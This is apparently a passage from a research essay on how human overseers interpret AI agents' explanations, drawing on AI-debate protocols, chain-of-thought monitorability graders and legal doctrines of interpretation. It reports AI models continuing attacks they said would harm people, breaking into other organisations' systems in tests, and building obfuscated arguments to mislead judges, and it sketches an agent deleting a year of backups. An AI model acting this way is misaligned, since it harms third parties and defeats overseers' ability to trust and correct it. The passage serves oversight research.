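A single consultant easily changed judges' minds in both directions. Of the judges who started out wrong, 74.7% ended up right after the consultant argued for the truth. Of those who started out right, only 49.3% stayed right after the consultant argued for a falsehood. Overall, Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time after a truthful consultant and 37% after a misleading one. If those rates held, consultancy would beat debate's 70% once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time, as many models are on ordinary questions. The argument for debate is therefore strongest when the AI may be wrong or misleading, as in the certificate case.

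Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges who correct a mistake also correct the belief behind it, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also think that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. The team chose ten such topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a hidden source.

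Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been due to chance. In another group, the team asked after the debate about a different claim that depended on the same general belief. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carried over to the new claim, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

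AI judges did worse. When the system prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief, it chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% under the same conditions. The judges may have taken the prompt as an instruction to play a role, so the test may measure obedience as well as belief. Even so, a company that replaces its engineer with an AI judge can't count on debate to correct the judge's premises.

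### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Even an open-minded judge needs someone to show her the false premise. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that there is an error somewhere in the proof that the test works. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

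Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. But for every physics question they had been studying, they found that a debater could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues from that claim, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several false claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

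Suppose the agent defends its note with 200 steps about scheduled jobs, configuration files and backup servers, and one step is wrong. An engineer who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The agent's opponent in the debate may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to help her find the error. She can check a single certificate by visiting the website, but an agent's decisions often have consequences that nobody can check so quickly.

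The honest side can have the opposite problem: it knows the answer but can't break its reasons into steps. Experts are often confident because of long experience, and a layperson may be unable to follow any argument that would justify the same confidence. A model's unstated premise could likewise be something it learned from millions of examples and can't easily put into words.

### Asking for probabilities

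Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge. In each round Alice receives

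weight × direction × (value implied by Bob's new estimates − his earlier estimate)

where direction is +1 if she said he was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the weights grow from round to round.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and a 0% chance that all ten are true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again among ten smaller claims, he is off by only about one point. Alice gains very little, and Bob has rejected her conclusion without finding the error.

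Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average gains in this way with computing effort comparable to hers, provided she divides each claim into only a few parts. An honest Alice can win too, but only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the following always holds:

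each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε → conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

A conclusion that depends only on the date has a ρ of 1, because a 5% chance of being wrong about the date means a 5% chance of being wrong about the conclusion. If the conclusion needs 20 subclaims to be true together, ρ is 20. A 5% chance of error in each could then make the conclusion certain to be wrong, if exactly one of them is always false. Alice may lose with an unstable argument even if she is right, because the protocol has no way to distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

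Three additional authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem. The guarantee concerns the debaters' average rewards, so the judge may still be misled in a particular debate. It also treats the person's final verdict as the truth, so if the engineer herself believed it was 2025, training would reward Alice for agreeing with her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved.

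### Learning the background assumptions

Christiano proposed instead writing down the background assumptions before anyone argues about a particular case. He called this "learning the prior" (a prior is what somebody believes before seeing the evidence), and it is also known as imitative generalisation. The aim is to find a set of assumptions, z, that people consider plausible and that also predicts the data a model would learn from.

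*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the new ones are on grass. An ordinary model might learn that a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom. To avoid this, the developers search for written instructions z that make the following sum as large as possible:

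log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the correct label y for photograph x if they accepted the instructions, and Σ adds this up over all the labelled photographs. Asking people about every candidate set of instructions would take too long, so models learn to imitate their judgments.

Suppose "white pixels at the bottom" and "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" predict the labels equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If people give the pixel description a probability of one in a million and the dog description one in a hundred, the dog description scores higher by log 10,000, or about 9.2. People then follow the higher-scoring description to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to label the rest as they would.

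This suggests we could also fill the gap in an explanation with what people would believe if they had studied all the model's evidence. The approach resembles Grandy's principle of humanity, except that the beliefs are written down where the engineer can read them. One such belief might be that a model's training text always ends some time before anyone uses the model. These written beliefs could guide a new agent, but they replace the old agent's own beliefs, so they wouldn't reveal what it was thinking when it wrote the note.

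The main difficulty is that a z containing everything a large model knows would be far too long for anyone to read. *Notes on Learning the Prior* distinguishes using z from judging it. A person may need only the entry on huskies to label one photograph, but she has to consider all of z to judge how plausible it is, and small errors compound. If z had 100,000 independent entries and people overrated the probability of each by only 0.1%, they would overrate the probability of the whole by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Two entries thousands of pages apart can also contradict each other even though each is plausible separately.

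Debate between two AIs over the parts of z that matter could help, but a debater could use obfuscated arguments to defend a bad entry. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. To include such knowledge, z could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts, so that people could use a part that detects pointed ears without knowing how it works. Somebody would still have to check the labels, because a part that detects snow could be labeled "husky" and still fit the original photographs perfectly.

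Christiano later thought that z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network more closely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then become a form of interpretability, with the engineer again checking descriptions of a model's internal states. It also quotes Barnes as saying that she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

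## How law decides whose knowledge completes a text

Courts have to decide whose knowledge fills a gap, because a judge must rule for one side in a dispute over a contract, a statute or an official decision even when the text leaves out the premise that would settle it. Over several centuries, judges have worked out when to rely on what the author had in mind, what the reader understood, or what a reasonable person would have known. They have developed the last of these, the standard-reader rule, in particular detail.

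### When the parties meant different things

American courts often start from section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, titled "Whose Meaning Prevails". The Restatement is a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. It isn't a statute, but courts cite it frequently. Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a chapter for law students, includes the section in full.

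If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs, even if it looks odd to an outsider. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contractor is to be paid by the square yard of concrete surface in a bridge deck. The sides and bottom are surfaces too, but both parties had based their estimates on the top alone, so only the top counts.

If the parties to a contract attached different meanings to a term, the court looks at what each knew or had reason to know about the other's meaning. Suppose Ann meant one thing and Ben another. Ann's meaning prevails if Ben knew what she meant and she didn't know that he meant something different. It also prevails if Ben had reason to know her meaning and she had no reason to know his. If neither test favours Ann or Ben, neither has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no contract.

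Lawyers often illustrate that last outcome with *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case in the English Court of Exchequer. The buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and the buyers refused the cotton from the December ship, saying they had meant the October one. The seller's lawyer argued that the ship's name mattered only if the ship sank, and that an unstated intention was "of no avail". The buyers' lawyer replied that if the two sides had meant different ships, they had never agreed. The judges stopped him there and found for the buyers in one sentence, without giving reasons. They ruled on the written pleadings, so nobody had yet proved which ship either side meant.

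A court can also decide a case without finding out what both sides meant. In 1957, a Swiss company bought frozen "chicken" from a New York seller and found that the larger birds were stewing hens. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had to decide, as Judge Friendly put it, "what is chicken?" The buyer claimed that the poultry trade used the word only for young birds fit for broiling and frying. But the seller had just entered the trade, and under New York law a trade's usage applies to a newcomer only if he knew it or it was so widely known that the court can infer he did.

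The buyer could show neither. One of its own witnesses, who bought for Swiss cooperatives, wrote "broiler" in his orders when he wanted a broiler. Government grading rules, which the contract mentioned at least obliquely, listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The buyer had also offered only 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when broilers of that weight cost 35 to 37 cents, and it can't have expected the seller to agree to a loss. Friendly concluded that the seller had sincerely meant any chicken, and that this counted only because it matched an objective meaning of the word. He didn't decide what the buyer had meant, because the buyer, as plaintiff, had to prove that the contract used the narrower sense and had failed to do so.

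In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case also included in Open Casebook, the appeal court sent the dispute back because the trial judge had not asked whether either party knew, or had reason to know, how the other understood their contract. A developer had to finish subdividing a landowner's property by a certain date or pay more rent for the earlier years. He thought this meant preparing every lot for building, while she thought it meant at least starting the buildings. The trial judge found that they had never agreed on the meaning, but awarded her $93,695.75 under a rule that resolves doubts against whoever drafted the contract. The appeal court held that this rule was not designed to discover what the parties meant, and that it made little sense between two experienced parties who had negotiated the clause.

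Section 201 can be applied to the certificate note by treating the note as a term the agent and the engineer agreed to. The agent meant that the certificate had three months left. The engineer took the note to mean that a certificate that expired nine months ago doesn't need renewal. Neither knew what the other meant, so the result depends on what each had reason to know.

| Did the agent have reason to know that she had a different date in mind? | Did she have reason to know that the agent did? | Whose meaning prevails |
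|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The agent's |
| Yes | No | The engineer's |
| No | No | Neither |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |

An agent that could have read the server's clock had reason to know the date. An engineer who knew that the model's training text ended in 2025, and that its prompt contained no date, had reason to suspect that the agent was using an outdated one. Comparing what each had reason to know seems a fair way to decide which of them should have prevented the misunderstanding, but the engineer can make that comparison only if she already knows what the agent meant. Section 201 sets out how a court should treat a difference in belief once somebody has found it, so it can't replace finding it.

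### The reasonable reader

English courts ask what a document would mean to a reasonable person and put less weight on what each party had in mind. Lord Hoffmann gave the best-known statement of this approach in the House of Lords case *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997). Financial advisers had persuaded mostly elderly home owners to mortgage their homes and invest the money, and many lost heavily. A compensation scheme paid them and in return took over their legal claims. The scheme's form let the investors keep one kind of claim against the building society that had lent the money: "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" that would reduce their debt.

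On a literal reading, the investors kept every claim of that kind, including claims for damages, so the scheme had paid compensation without getting the right to sue one of the few parties with any money. Rescission means undoing the mortgage, and undue influence is only one ground for it. Hoffmann compared the wording to a lease that forbids "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)". He concluded that the drafter had put the bracket in the wrong place and had meant investors to keep only claims for rescission, on whatever ground. A plain-language note that came with the form supported this reading, since it said that investors were giving up all their rights against anyone else.

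Hoffmann's reasonable person has all the background knowledge that would reasonably have been available to the parties when they made the contract. That includes "absolutely anything" that would have affected how such a person understood the words, and it can lead him to conclude that the parties used the wrong words. But he may not look at their earlier negotiations or at what they said they intended. Hoffmann admitted that this exclusion differs from how people understand each other in ordinary life, and justified it as practical policy. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought that the literal reading produced a perfectly tolerable result and that his colleagues had moved from interpreting the form to "creative interpretation".

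Article 8 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods combines the author's knowledge with a standard reader's. A court interprets a party's statement according to that party's intent if the other party knew the intent or "could not have been unaware" of it. Otherwise, the court interprets the statement as a reasonable person of the same kind as the other party would have understood it in the same circumstances. The court also considers the negotiations, which Hoffmann excluded, and how the parties behaved afterwards.

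UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's commission on trade law, reviewed how courts had applied the article. A party's secret intent doesn't count, and whoever claims that the other side knew of an intent has to prove it. Courts therefore settle most disputes by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the words. In one such case, an expert bought a fourteen-year-old machine and complained about its quality. The court held that the seller could expect such a buyer to know the limits of a machine that old.

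These cases let us state the standard-reader rule more fully than "what a reasonable person would know." Before reading the explanation, an overseer has to make four decisions, each of which can change the result: how expert the standard reader is, which facts that reader has, when the reading takes place, and which evidence the reader must ignore.

Hoffmann's reader has only the background that was available to both parties. If the agent could have checked a clock, that background includes the date, and the reader sees at once that something is wrong with the note, though not what. If the agent had no access to the date, the reader doesn't have it either. Oddly, this makes the note easier to understand, because someone who doesn't know the date and reads that a certificate "is valid until March 2026" will naturally suppose that the writer thought March 2026 was still to come.

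Article 8's reader is a reasonable person of the engineer's kind, so she knows that it is December 2026. An ordinary server administrator would find the note absurd, but one with experience of AI agents would know that models often have an outdated idea of the date, and would suspect this among the first explanations. The standard-reader rule can therefore help the engineer work out roughly what the model believed, as long as the standard reader knows what kinds of mistakes models make.

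A fixed, written list of what the reader knows would also remove some of the disagreement among Chen and colleagues' participants about whether common sense allowed a prediction at all. But somebody has to write the list, and the most important mistakes may be ones nobody thought to include.

### Contracts made by programs

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract and no person is watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded with its own software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing orders, and the exchange ran out of offers over several days.

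The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying the cryptocurrency Ether with Bitcoin at the best price on offer. The only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

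Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But the trades took place around midnight, and nobody at B2C2 knew about them at the time. The majority reasoned that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. Such a program does just what its programmer told it to do, so they held that a court should examine the programmer's state of mind to learn what lay behind the program's offer. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. If only his knowledge when writing it counted, a programmer who learned of a mistake later could leave the program running to exploit it.

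The question then became whether the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept a price of 10 Bitcoin, and set the price to exploit that. The trial judge found that he had not. Boonen put the figure in because his software stopped working when it had too few prices to calculate from, and because such an extreme price would protect B2C2 if a trade went through. The majority accepted this finding. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about the exchange's reliability, not about any term of the contracts, so they let the trades stand.

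Lord Mance dissented. He objected to judging in advance whether every trade at such a price would have to be a mistake, because that ignored the circumstances of the actual trades. He proposed asking what any reasonable trader who knew those circumstances would have thought. Mance had no doubt about the answer, because when Boonen himself saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't agree to accept whatever a malfunction produces. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since no third party had yet relied on them. The majority thought his kind of test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without a human check and the court should not add one afterwards.

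The majority's approach suits a trained model badly, even though a language model can also give the same output for the same input, at least in principle, if its operators turn off the random element in how it chooses words. The majority relied on the fact that a person had chosen the number 10 and could explain why. Nobody chose the model's belief that it is still December 2025. The developer trained the model on text that ended at some point, and the company left the date out of the prompt. If the engineer questions both about their state of mind, she will learn that they knew what year it was. The trial judge had foreseen this difficulty and expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

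One part of the majority's approach does carry over. If the company found out in June that its agent had the wrong date and left the agent running, a court could reasonably count that knowledge against the company in December. This helps to decide who should pay for the expired certificate, but the engineer learns nothing new from it about why the agent left the certificate alone.

Mance's test doesn't require access to anyone's mind, so it works as well for a trained model as for Boonen's program. Any competent administrator who knew the date would see that the certificate note must involve an error or a deception, but the test can't tell which. Mance needed to know only that something fundamental had gone wrong, but the engineer has to find out what went wrong before she can fix it.

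### Reasons that officials gave

Judges who review government decisions face a text much more like the agent's note, because an official has acted and given incomplete reasons. American law on this begins with *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them profit, saying that earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust forbade it. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't go so far. The Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience of reorganisations. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that basis.

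Applied with complete strictness, this would invalidate almost every decision, since no official writes down every step. In *Bowman Transportation v. Arkansas-Best Freight System* (1974), the Court reviewed a decision to let three haulage companies run new routes in the southern United States. It repeated that judges may not supply a justification the agency never gave, but said they should uphold a decision that is less than ideally clear if the agency's path "may reasonably be discerned".

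Together, the two cases imply that a judge may add an unstated premise if the agency's own words, and the evidence in front of it at the time, show that the agency was relying on that premise, but not merely because the premise would justify the result. Suppose an agency refuses permission for a footbridge because "the river floods every spring". It hasn't said that floods damage footbridges, but it was obviously relying on that premise, so a judge can supply it. If the agency's lawyers later argue that hardly anybody would use the bridge, the judge has to ignore that argument, even if it is true. In Ennis's terms, the judge may supply used assumptions but not assumptions that are only needed. An overseer could apply the same rule to an AI agent's log.

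The rule doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons were the real ones. After losing in 1943, the Commission reached the same result with better reasons, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it. Judges also seldom question officials about what they were thinking. They made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had said he wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights, but the record showed he had decided to add the question before looking for another department to request it. The Court rejected his explanation as contrived. This is the legal counterpart of the hidden-motive completion, and the judges could recognise it only because they had emails and other documents besides the explanation.

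The rule in *Chenery* also exists partly because Congress had given the Commission the power to decide. A court that replaced the Commission's reason with a better one would have been making the decision itself.

### Ordinary readers and honest mistakes

With statutes, the dispute is over whether to follow the legislature's intent or an ordinary reader's understanding. In 1892, the Supreme Court considered a law that banned bringing foreigners to the United States under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church had hired a minister from England. The Court accepted that the words covered him but ruled for the church, reasoning that Congress had been worried about cheap manual labour and could not have meant to keep out clergymen. Textualists, who hold that judges should apply a statute as an ordinary reader would have understood it when it passed, regard that decision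 as a classic error. The law made exceptions for actors, singers and lecturers, among others, but not for ministers.

Textualists also doubt that a legislature has a collective intent. Hundreds of members may vote for the same words with different aims, or with no view on the disputed point. An engineer may have similar doubts about the intent of a model that states one year but chooses verbs that imply another. She can still ask how an ordinary reader would understand the note, but the answer would not be a true account of why the agent acted.

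Ordinary readers don't always agree either. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on dismissing people because of their sex protects gay and transgender employees. All nine justices appealed to what the words would have meant to the public in 1964, but they split six to three.

Criminal law more often depends on what a particular person actually believed. In *R v Williams*, an English appeal from the 1980s, Williams had seen a man dragging a youth along the street and hitting him. Thinking it was an assault, he punched the man, who had in fact caught the youth robbing a woman. The trial judge told the jury that the mistake excused Williams only if it was reasonable. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because an honest mistake was enough. In New York, by contrast, someone who claims self-defence must have had reasonable grounds for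 believing he was in danger. The state's highest court held this in 1986, in the case of a subway passenger who had shot four young men.

Even in England, the defendant's honest belief determines only which facts the jury assumes. The jury then asks whether the force he used was reasonable on those facts. In his dissent at the Singapore Court of Appeal, Mance described the same two steps in the law on people who dishonestly help others to breach a trust. The court first establishes what the person knew, then judges whether their conduct, given that knowledge, was honest by ordinary standards.

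These two steps combine the model's-knowledge rule with the standard-reader rule, and they suit an overseer well. The engineer would use the agent's own beliefs for the facts and judge its reasoning by a competent administrator's standard. An agent that thought it was December 2025 and one that wrongly expected a job to renew the certificate both had the facts wrong but reasoned soundly. A third agent that knew the date, expected no renewal, wanted the site to work and still left the certificate alone fails the second step. If the engineer used her own knowledge for both steps, all three agents would look equally incompetent.

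The first step is the difficult one, and the courts' usual method for it depends on the defendant being human. A jury can't see what Williams believed, but it can ask how likely anyone in his position was to believe it, and treat an unreasonable belief as probably invented. The Singapore judges said that a court may infer what a person actually knew partly from what a reasonable person would have known, and may treat someone who shut his eyes to the obvious as having known. This method works quite well for people but gives the wrong answer for the agent. People normally know what year it is, so a jury would confidently conclude that the agent knew too and that its note was a lie.

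### Where courts and overseers differ

Judges also handle gaps in several ways that don't involve discovering what someone believed. In *Interpretation and Construction*, Klass distinguishes interpretation, which means finding out what words mean, from construction, which means determining their legal effect. A court interprets first, but its final answer depends on both.

Construction can go as far as supplying a missing term. Under Section 204 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook also includes, if the parties left out an essential term, the court supplies one that is reasonable in the circumstances. For example, if a sale contract has no price, the court sets a reasonable one. According to the official comment, searching for what the parties meant is "fruitless" if they did not foresee the situation, so the court should supply a term that fits the community's standards of fairness rather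 than imagine what they would have negotiated. This is sensible for a contract, because the parties need a price and a fair one will do. But an engineer who supplied the agent's missing premise by asking what would be fair or reasonable would be inventing a belief for it.

The same caution applies to rules about who bears the loss. Resolving doubts against the drafter encourages people to write clearly and protects those who had no say in the wording. A judge uses the burden of proof to decide a case when the evidence doesn't settle it. Both rules could help decide what a developer owes a customer, but they give the engineer no reason to think that the completion they favour is true.

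Bayern, a scholar of contract law, traces much of the disagreement over interpretation to a conflict between doing justice in each case and having general rules that people can rely on. Some courts prefer a reading of a contract that everybody could have predicted to a more accurate one, and courts in most American states still stay closer to the written text than the Restatement recommends. An overseer usually has less reason to give up accuracy for predictability, because the engineer can leave the matter open, question the agent, change its clock and run the task again, while a judge has to give a final ruling on events that nobody can repeat.

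The most important difference is in how much background the parties share. In *Frigaliment*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York would have inferred that a newcomer knew a usage if it was notorious enough. Hoffmann's background and Article 8's reasonable person also rely on the assumption that the better known a fact is, the more likely any given party is to know it. That assumption can fail for a language model, which may recall a formula that only a few hundred physicists use but be wrong about what year it is. A standard reader for AI explanations would therefore need a separate account of what models tend to know, a kind of account that courts have never had to write for people.

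Recent attempts to bring legal interpretation to AI mostly concern the opposite case, in which the AI is the reader. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues propose adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason and make decisions. Developers also increasingly govern models with principles in ordinary language, which different readers can apply differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies for this problem on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The first is to rewrite ambiguous rules, much as a legislature amends a statute, and the second is to tell the interpreter how to read them, much as courts follow established maxims. Both made a panel of interpreters agree more often.

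A similar panel could stand in for the standard reader of an AI's explanation, and an overseer could consult it thousands of times a day. But He and colleagues measured consistency, and a panel's members can agree because they share a mistake, like two debaters who rely on the same outdated date.

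## Choosing an attribution for each purpose of oversight

The engineer may need the certificate note for several jobs, whereas a judge fills the gaps in a text to settle one dispute. She wants to know whether the certificate needs renewing, what the agent will do with the next one, and what to repair. She may also have to approve the agent's plans, and a developer may use her ratings of the agent's explanations to train the next model. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three occasions for oversight: auditing a model before people use it, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Several of her jobs can come up on each occasion, and no single rule about whose knowledge should fill the gaps suits all of them.

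### Truth, prediction and diagnosis

To find out whether the conclusion is true, she should write down a premise that would support it and check that premise against the world, whatever anyone believes, herself included. For example, the agent doesn't need to renew the certificate if a job on the server will do it, even if the agent has no information about the job. In Ennis's terms, such a premise is a needed assumption. She should write it down because people rarely check a premise they have supplied without noticing. Hers may be wrong, as the physicists' premises were when they marked GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as errors.

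To predict the agent's next action, she needs the beliefs that will guide it, including false ones. That is why simulation precision rose from 80% to 89% in the invented study when the reader used the model's beliefs. But an agent may not act on the beliefs it states. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often continued an attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. As the task went on, Claude Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that its target was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. So a belief she elicits early in a long task may have changed by the end. When an agent's answers and actions disagree, she should predict from its actions.

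To diagnose a fault, she has to compare the agent's beliefs with the facts. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes effective monitoring as detecting mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies. The comparison helps her tell a mistake from the other two. If the agent has a stale date, that false belief explains its decision, whereas an agent that wants the certificate to lapse could make the same decision even if it knew the correct date.

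A fault can have several causes. In the tests where Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, their instructions had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at the UK institute to motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as to poor operational security. Someone who considered only the false belief would correct the network settings and leave the two faults in the models in place.

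### Approving an action

Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete "the corrupted backups". The engineer reasonably assumes that these backups failed an integrity check, and agrees. But the agent thinks it is December 2025, and it has classed every backup from 2026 as corrupted because their dates seem to be in the future. The engineer has therefore approved the loss of a year's data.

Her mistake was to approve a plan the agent didn't have. When she approves an action, she should rely only on the reasons the agent has stated and on premises that any standard reader would supply. Similarly, the Supreme Court in *Chenery* would uphold an agency's order only on the ground the agency had relied on. "Corrupted" fails this test because another administrator might take it to mean a disk error or an interrupted transfer. She should send the request back and ask what is wrong with each backup,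 so that the agent would have to mention the dates.

The rule is weak where people would all fill a gap the same way and only the agent would fill it differently. Every standard reader in December 2026 would supply the same year, for example, so leaving the year out looks safe. The description of the standard reader therefore has to list things that models often get wrong, such as the date and whether the situation is real. The agent would have to state these even though any person would take them for granted. This makes requests longer and approvals slower, so it is probably worth doing only for actions that are hard to undo.

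### Rewarding explanations in training

Developers who reward explanations in training want people to be able to use them, so the reader's knowledge is the right one to fill the gaps with. Using it also encourages models to state their false beliefs.

Developers might instead reward explanations for being convincing. This is risky because readers who find an explanation convincing have often filled its gaps with sensible assumptions of their own, so the model learns to leave gaps that readers will fill in its favour. An agent trained this way might write "renewal is handled automatically" whether or not it had looked for a renewal job. Rewarding correct predictions takes more compute, because the developer also has to run the model on the follow-up questions, but it makes the reward depend on what the model does.

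### Whose knowledge the graders use

Having another AI read and score the explanation takes less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two scores, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the chain of thought. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer. The grader's instructions include examples about a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5.

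| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and gives the whole calculation | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the whole calculation without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Gives only the last step, that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives complete reasoning in German to a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the chain of thought loses a mark for leaving out the theorem, even though most people who could follow the calculation would supply that premise.

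The grader should imagine the person who set the task, with their language and expertise. In principle this is a standard reader, but in practice the grader has to guess how much the person knows, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's own ability implicitly determines which steps a model may skip. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, five models scored 97% to 100% of the possible marks for legibility on difficult problems, and 95% to 99% for coverage.

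They graded only chains of thought that led to correct answers, because a model that gets a hard problem wrong is often confused, and they wanted to measure openness separately from ability. This excludes most explanations that rest on a false belief. The certificate note would not have qualified, and if it had, its coverage score would have depended on what year the grader thought it was. A grader that also thought it was 2025 would find nothing missing, while one that knew it was December 2026 could not get from the stated reason to the conclusion.

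Graders also seem to overlook gaps in sound reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps, and had three AI models mark what remained for coverage. When 70% of those steps were gone, the average mark was still about 3 out of 4, which is meant to indicate that most of the necessary reasoning is present. A grader that had seen the deleted steps gave lower marks. Mittal and Arike think the graders took smooth text as a sign of completeness. The graders may also have filled in the missing steps themselves without noticing.

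Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used two small models as less knowledgeable readers. They gave these readers longer and longer portions of a chain of thought and recorded how often they reached the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems of the 12 models compared, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness to the small models. The same model had scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage with Emmons and colleagues' grader. Both results can be right, since the tests differed and small models are not people, but reasoning that looks complete to a strong reader may not help a weak one much.

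*Ring-Zero* (2026), which is about training a trillion-parameter model to reason, instructs its grader to imagine a reader who needs no "external context". But the same instructions tell the grader to mark down false statements, which requires the grader to use its own knowledge. A chain of thought that was easy to follow but relied on the wrong year would therefore get a lower score for comprehensibility.

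Even a reader who can follow every line of reasoning may not know which one mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models many times from different points in their reasoning to measure how much each step changed the chance of the final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps began with nearly the same words about a possible error. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. AI graders that saw only the text picked out such steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best achievable score.

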